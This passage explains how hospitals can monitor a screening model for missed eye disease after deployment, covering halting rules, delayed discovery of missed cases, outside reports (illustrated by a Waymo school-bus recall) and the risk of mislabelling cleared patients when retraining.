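The hospitals could agree in advance to stop clearing patients automatically if the sample contains ten or more missed cases. With detection at 95%, this would happen by chance in about 1% of three-month periods. If detection fell to 80%, the rule would halt automatic clearing within three months more than 95% of the time. A smaller hospital, or one watching for failures in a rare group, would need longer. It could check more of the photographs that fell just below the threshold, as long as every cleared patient could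 be selected and the calculation accounts for their unequal chances of selection. A few cleared patients should also have a full eye examination, because re-reading a photograph can't reveal disease it doesn't show.

Other missed cases are discovered only when patients return with symptoms, so early counts of missed cases are too low. Suppose the model detected 400 cases and missed 100, and 30% of the missed patients return within a year. The hospitals then know of only 30 missed cases and would calculate a detection rate of 93%, when the true rate is 80%. Dividing 30 by 0.3 gives the correct number of missed cases, but the 30% has to be estimated from earlier patients and may have changed. A new model will also look safer than an old one if its patients have had less time to return, so the hospitals should compare both models at the same interval after screening.

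Some of those patients will go to another clinic, so outside reports matter too. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. The school district in Austin, Texas, then told the regulator of five more incidents in November, after the update. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many buses the cars met, but the five incidents showed that the problem remained. The eye hospitals could ask opticians and family doctors to report any disease they find in a patient whom the model had cleared.

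Selective outcomes also make poor training data. If the hospitals retrain the model and label every cleared patient "healthy", the 100 missed cases will be wrongly labelled and add to confirmation bias. The photographs of cleared patients should stay unlabelled until an expert has checked them.
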